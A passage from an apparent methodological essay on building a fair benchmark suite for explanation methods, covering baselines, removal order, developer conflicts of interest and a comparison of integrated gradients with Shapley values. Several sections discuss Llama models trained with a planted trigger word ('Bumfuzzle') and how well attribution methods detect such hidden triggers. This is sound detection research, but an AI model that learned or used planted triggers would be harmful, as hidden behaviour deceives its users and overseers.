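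The task with no evidence requires a measure that uses the raw scores. Katakam, for example, divides every method's scores by their total size before comparing them. Scores of 0.002 and 0.001 then become 67% and 33%, as would scores of 2 and 1, so near-zero scores can look like strong evidence. Completeness doesn't guarantee small scores on this task either. If the output equals the baseline output, completeness requires the scores to sum to zero, but 5 and −5 also sum to zero.

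Planted shortcuts are most informative when the suite compares two networks, one trained on data with the cue and one trained on data without it. Lee and colleagues did something similar with shapes on textured backgrounds. They used one set of training images in which every shape appeared equally often on every background, and another in which certain shapes tended to appear on certain backgrounds. For convolutional networks, the share of relevance that three explanation methods put on the shape fell from 94–96% with the first set to 50–53% with the second. For vision transformers, it fell only from 68–71% to 49–58%. The smaller drop could reflect the methods or the transformers, so the suite should also swap the backgrounds to measure how much each network relies on them.

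### Rules for a fair test

Every test needs a stated question and baseline. Lee and colleagues' test of meaningful zeros fails because of its baseline. They give the example of a heart rate of zero, which a medical model should certainly use, and say that a good method would give it a nonzero score. But their formula for the expected score replaces the value with zero and records the change in output. If the heart rate is already zero, the output doesn't change, so the expected score is zero. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline also gives a score of zero, so it gets a perfect result on the hand-built network while making the error the test was supposed to catch. The test would work if the baseline were a normal heart rate.

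Designers must also show that the network learned the intended solution. Lee and colleagues trained two versions of a Llama model with a billion parameters to reply with a single Chinese character whenever a prompt contained the word "Bumfuzzle". Both did so every time. On a scale where 1 means that all the relevance falls on this word, the method of removing one word at a time scored 1.00 for one version but only 0.08 for the other. Every other method also did much worse on the second version, so the model or the set-up is probably the cause. A perfect response rate shows that the word is enough to trigger the reply, but the other words could still have an influence. The designers could check this by replacing them.

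The version with the clean result was also the less typical one. It solved 8% of a set of school maths problems, compared with about 50% for the original Llama. A suite should report such side effects, because an explanation method may find a cue more easily in a model with few other abilities.

Where possible, the test should use the original network and unaltered inputs, as Arras and colleagues did in CLEVR-XAI. Occlusion, SHAP and LIME work by altering the input, so for these methods designers must also check the network's answers on the altered inputs.

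Each task needs more than one trained network. On the test of meaningful zeros, the trained networks had an average squared error of 1.10 with a standard deviation of 2.02 across five trials, so at least one had learned the task badly. The average error of the explanations is then a poor measure of the methods. Designers should set an accuracy threshold in advance, discard networks that miss it, and report the spread across the rest.

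Each task also needs simple rules to compare explanation methods against. OpenXAI includes random scores, but a rule such as "highlight the last word" or "use the input's own value" is often much harder to beat. Designers can make sure a rule that ignores the network fails by training two networks on the same inputs. In the arithmetic task, one network could add the top row and the other the bottom row. Any rule that uses only the input would give the same scores for both networks and fail on at least one.

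The suite should run the same task on networks of increasing size, from a single memory cell through small transformers to current language models. For AND, a language model could learn to answer "yes" only if a prompt contains both of two invented words. The results would show whether a method that fails on the smallest network works better on larger ones. Gradient methods and LRP need access to a model's weights, so the largest models tested would need public weights. Computing time also matters at that size. Lee and colleagues tested sampled Shapley values on 100 prompts instead of 1,000 because the method took about ten times as long as the others.

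Finally, the suite has to specify the methods' settings. On the bird silhouettes, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues gave LIME 1,500 altered images per explanation and KernelSHAP only 25. This may partly explain why LIME scored higher at separating the bird from the background. It would be fairer to give each method the same number of model runs and report a second result at its recommended settings. Sarpong and Commey identify five choices that define a method: how it represents absent inputs, its baseline, its path from baseline to input, the altered inputs it samples, and its rule for passing relevance backwards. A results page should state all that apply, and the software version.

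### When the expected answer is a method's own formula

A test gives a method a built-in advantage if the test's designers compute the expected scores the same way the method computes its own. Gradient won the three-column table test partly for this reason, and occlusion has the same advantage in deletion tests. The advantage can be harder to see when designers remove inputs one after another, because the order of removal affects the scores.

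Lee and colleagues describe a credit score in which the weight of a client's salary depends on whether the client is old or young. Suppose the weight is 1 for a young client and 3 for an old one. An old client with a salary of 1 gets an output of 3. The baseline is a young client with no salary, whose output is 0.

| Source of the scores | Salary | Age |
|---|---|---|
| Remove salary first, then age | 3 | 0 |
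| Remove age first, then salary | 1 | 2 |
| Shapley value (average of both orders) | 2 | 1 |

Lee and colleagues use the first row as the correct answer. Integrated gradients had no error on their hand-built network, while sampled Shapley values had an error of 0.073. But exact Shapley values can't match the first row, even though they describe the client's score reasonably well. If the paper had used the second row instead, integrated gradients would have done worse than Shapley values.

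Lee and colleagues use the opposite order in their test of conflicting features. Suppose a normal temperature would contribute 1, but a fever-reducing drug cancels it, so the output is 0. Removing the drug first gives −1 for the drug and 1 for the temperature, which is the correct answer in their test. Removing the temperature first gives 0 for both. Integrated gradients also give 0 for both on the hand-built network, so their error is larger than that of Shapley values, which give half the expected amounts. If Lee and colleagues had removed the temperature first, integrated gradients would have been exactly right. In both tests, the order of removal determines which of the two methods has the smaller error.

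OpenXAI's artificial table may favour methods that measure small changes. A column that doesn't affect the label within a cluster gets an expected relevance of zero, but it can still help a network identify a row's cluster. Replacing its value with zero could make the row look as if it belongs to another cluster, or to none.

The simplest safeguard is to publish the formula for the expected scores and list the methods that compute the same thing. The suite can show these methods as references instead of ranking them with the others. It can also accept every answer that a reasonable order of removal produces. For the client above, a salary score between 1 and 3 would pass if the two scores sum to 3. This lenient test would still catch a method that gives most of the relevance to irrelevant inputs. To test the exact size of scores, designers can use weighted sums, where removal, integrated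 gradients and Shapley values give the same scores if they share a baseline.

### Who builds the tests

Developers of LRP built both the arithmetic tests and CLEVR-XAI, and versions of LRP did well on both. One of these developers, Wojciech Samek, also co-wrote Quantus.

This is no reason to dismiss the results, because LRP's developers have also published its failures, in the arithmetic tests and in the 2016 study of noisy digits, which Klaus-Robert Müller co-wrote. But developers know where their method works well, and this can influence their choice of task and settings even if they don't intend to mislead.

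Results from other groups are mixed. Poerner and colleagues, who had a competing method, recommended LRP, and Zhang and colleagues found it less biased than Deep-SHAP, but Hao's counting network and simulations with noise-cancelling inputs exposed weaknesses in LRP. Newer suites can't resolve this disagreement because OpenXAI, XAI-Units and the 2026 tests by Miró-Nicolau and colleagues all leave LRP out. Adding it to them would be an easy independent check.

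Like LRP's developers, some other researchers who test explanation methods have an interest in the outcome. Katakam's method ranked first on artificial tables he created himself. Three of the researchers behind XAI-Units also developed CAFE, a method designed to handle conflicting features, though they didn't include it in their published comparison.

Every developer could contribute tests to the suite and fix their method's settings before the other tests are public. Each method could then get one score on all the tests and another that leaves out its own developers' tests. A large gap between the two would be a warning that those tests may favor the method. Outsiders should run the comparison, because even well-meant tuning on the final tests can raise a method's score.

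### Arguments against a single suite

The most practical objection is that developers will build methods to score well on the tests. *DeepFaith* (2025) derives an objective for optimizing explanations from a unified treatment of ten faithfulness measures, and offers that objective as a substitute for known relevance. Katakam suggests that automated systems could use the scores on his artificial tables to select or tune explanation methods. Tuning is harmless if the tests represent what users need, but a method can score better on Katakam's noise columns, for example, by hiding what the network learned.

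Hidden tests would help, and they are easy to make when tasks are generated, since the organizers can draw new weights, words and networks for every round. The organizers should also hold back whole types of task, because a method tuned to sums would do well on any sum, even with new numbers. Outsiders can't spot mistakes in hidden tests, such as a wrong expected score for a heart rate of zero, but publishing each round's tests afterwards would let them find such mistakes and correct the results.

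A shared suite could also create false confidence. Dembinsky and colleagues cite research showing that people trust a prediction more when it comes with an explanation, often without examining the explanation. A lender could add to this trust by advertising that its method passed the standard suite, even if the suite had never tested a model like the lender's. An overall pass mark would encourage such claims. They would be harder to defend if the suite instead reported a separate result for each question, model type and model size, and showed where the method had not been tested.

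Tests with real users would show whether explanations that score well help anyone. Dembinsky and colleagues call human evaluation the gold standard for this purpose. But asking users how convincing they find an explanation would measure only plausibility. The suite should instead give them tasks with known answers, such as finding a planted fault or predicting whether lower debt would reverse a refusal, and compare their results with those of people who see no explanation.

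Differences in users' needs are a convincing argument against a single ranking of explanation methods, but a much weaker one against shared tests. Hedström and colleagues say that no single measure fits all tasks, and that evaluation depends on the application, the data, the model and the people involved. A climate researcher may want to know where a little more warming would change an estimate, while a loan applicant wants to know what counted against her. Both benefit if the tests relevant to them use the same networks and rules in every paper.

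### A sample profile of two methods

The table gives a partial profile of integrated gradients and sampled Shapley values, based on published results from XAI-Units. Lower numbers are better. All rows show errors except the last, which shows how much an explanation can change when the input changes slightly. For that row, Lee and colleagues used functions whose slope jumps at certain points.

| Test | Integrated gradients, hand-built | Shapley values, hand-built | Integrated gradients, trained | Shapley values, trained |
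|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.003 | 0.001 |
| Irrelevant inputs | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.006 | 0.001 |
| AND | 0.000 | 0.010 | 0.044 | 0.045 |
| OR | 0.000 | 0.010 | 0.034 | 0.034 |
| Interaction | 0.000 | 0.073 | 0.084 | 0.074 |
| Conflicting features | 0.175 | 0.055 | 0.060 | 0.068 |
| Stability | 1.896 | 0.825 | 17.943 | 0.999 |

The two methods hardly differ on weighted sums, AND, or OR. The small errors of the Shapley values on the hand-built networks for AND and OR probably come from sampling. The larger differences for interaction and conflicting features on hand-built networks depend on the order of removal, so they shouldn't count for or against either method. On trained networks, the differences in these two rows are smaller than the standard deviations.

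Stability is the one clear difference in the table. A single overall score would hide this by making Shapley values look much better across all the tests. Averaged over the seven rows for trained networks, integrated gradients would score 2.6 and Shapley values 0.17, but 99% of the 2.6 comes from the stability test. A lender whose model changes its behaviour sharply at certain thresholds has good reason to prefer Shapley values. These results give her little reason to prefer either method for a model without such jumps.

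On the language model with the cleaner trigger, Shapley values put far more relevance on the planted word than integrated gradients did, scoring 0.67 compared with 0.04. Both methods scored close to zero on the other version. XAI-Units doesn't test long-range dependence, noise cancelling or texts without evidence, so the profile has no results for them.

On this evidence, an engineer looking for a hidden instruction in a prompt would choose Shapley values over integrated gradients if she can accept the longer running time. She should also try removing one word at a time, which is simpler and scored 1.00 on the same model. But a single trigger word is the easiest case for this method, which could miss a trigger word that appears twice.
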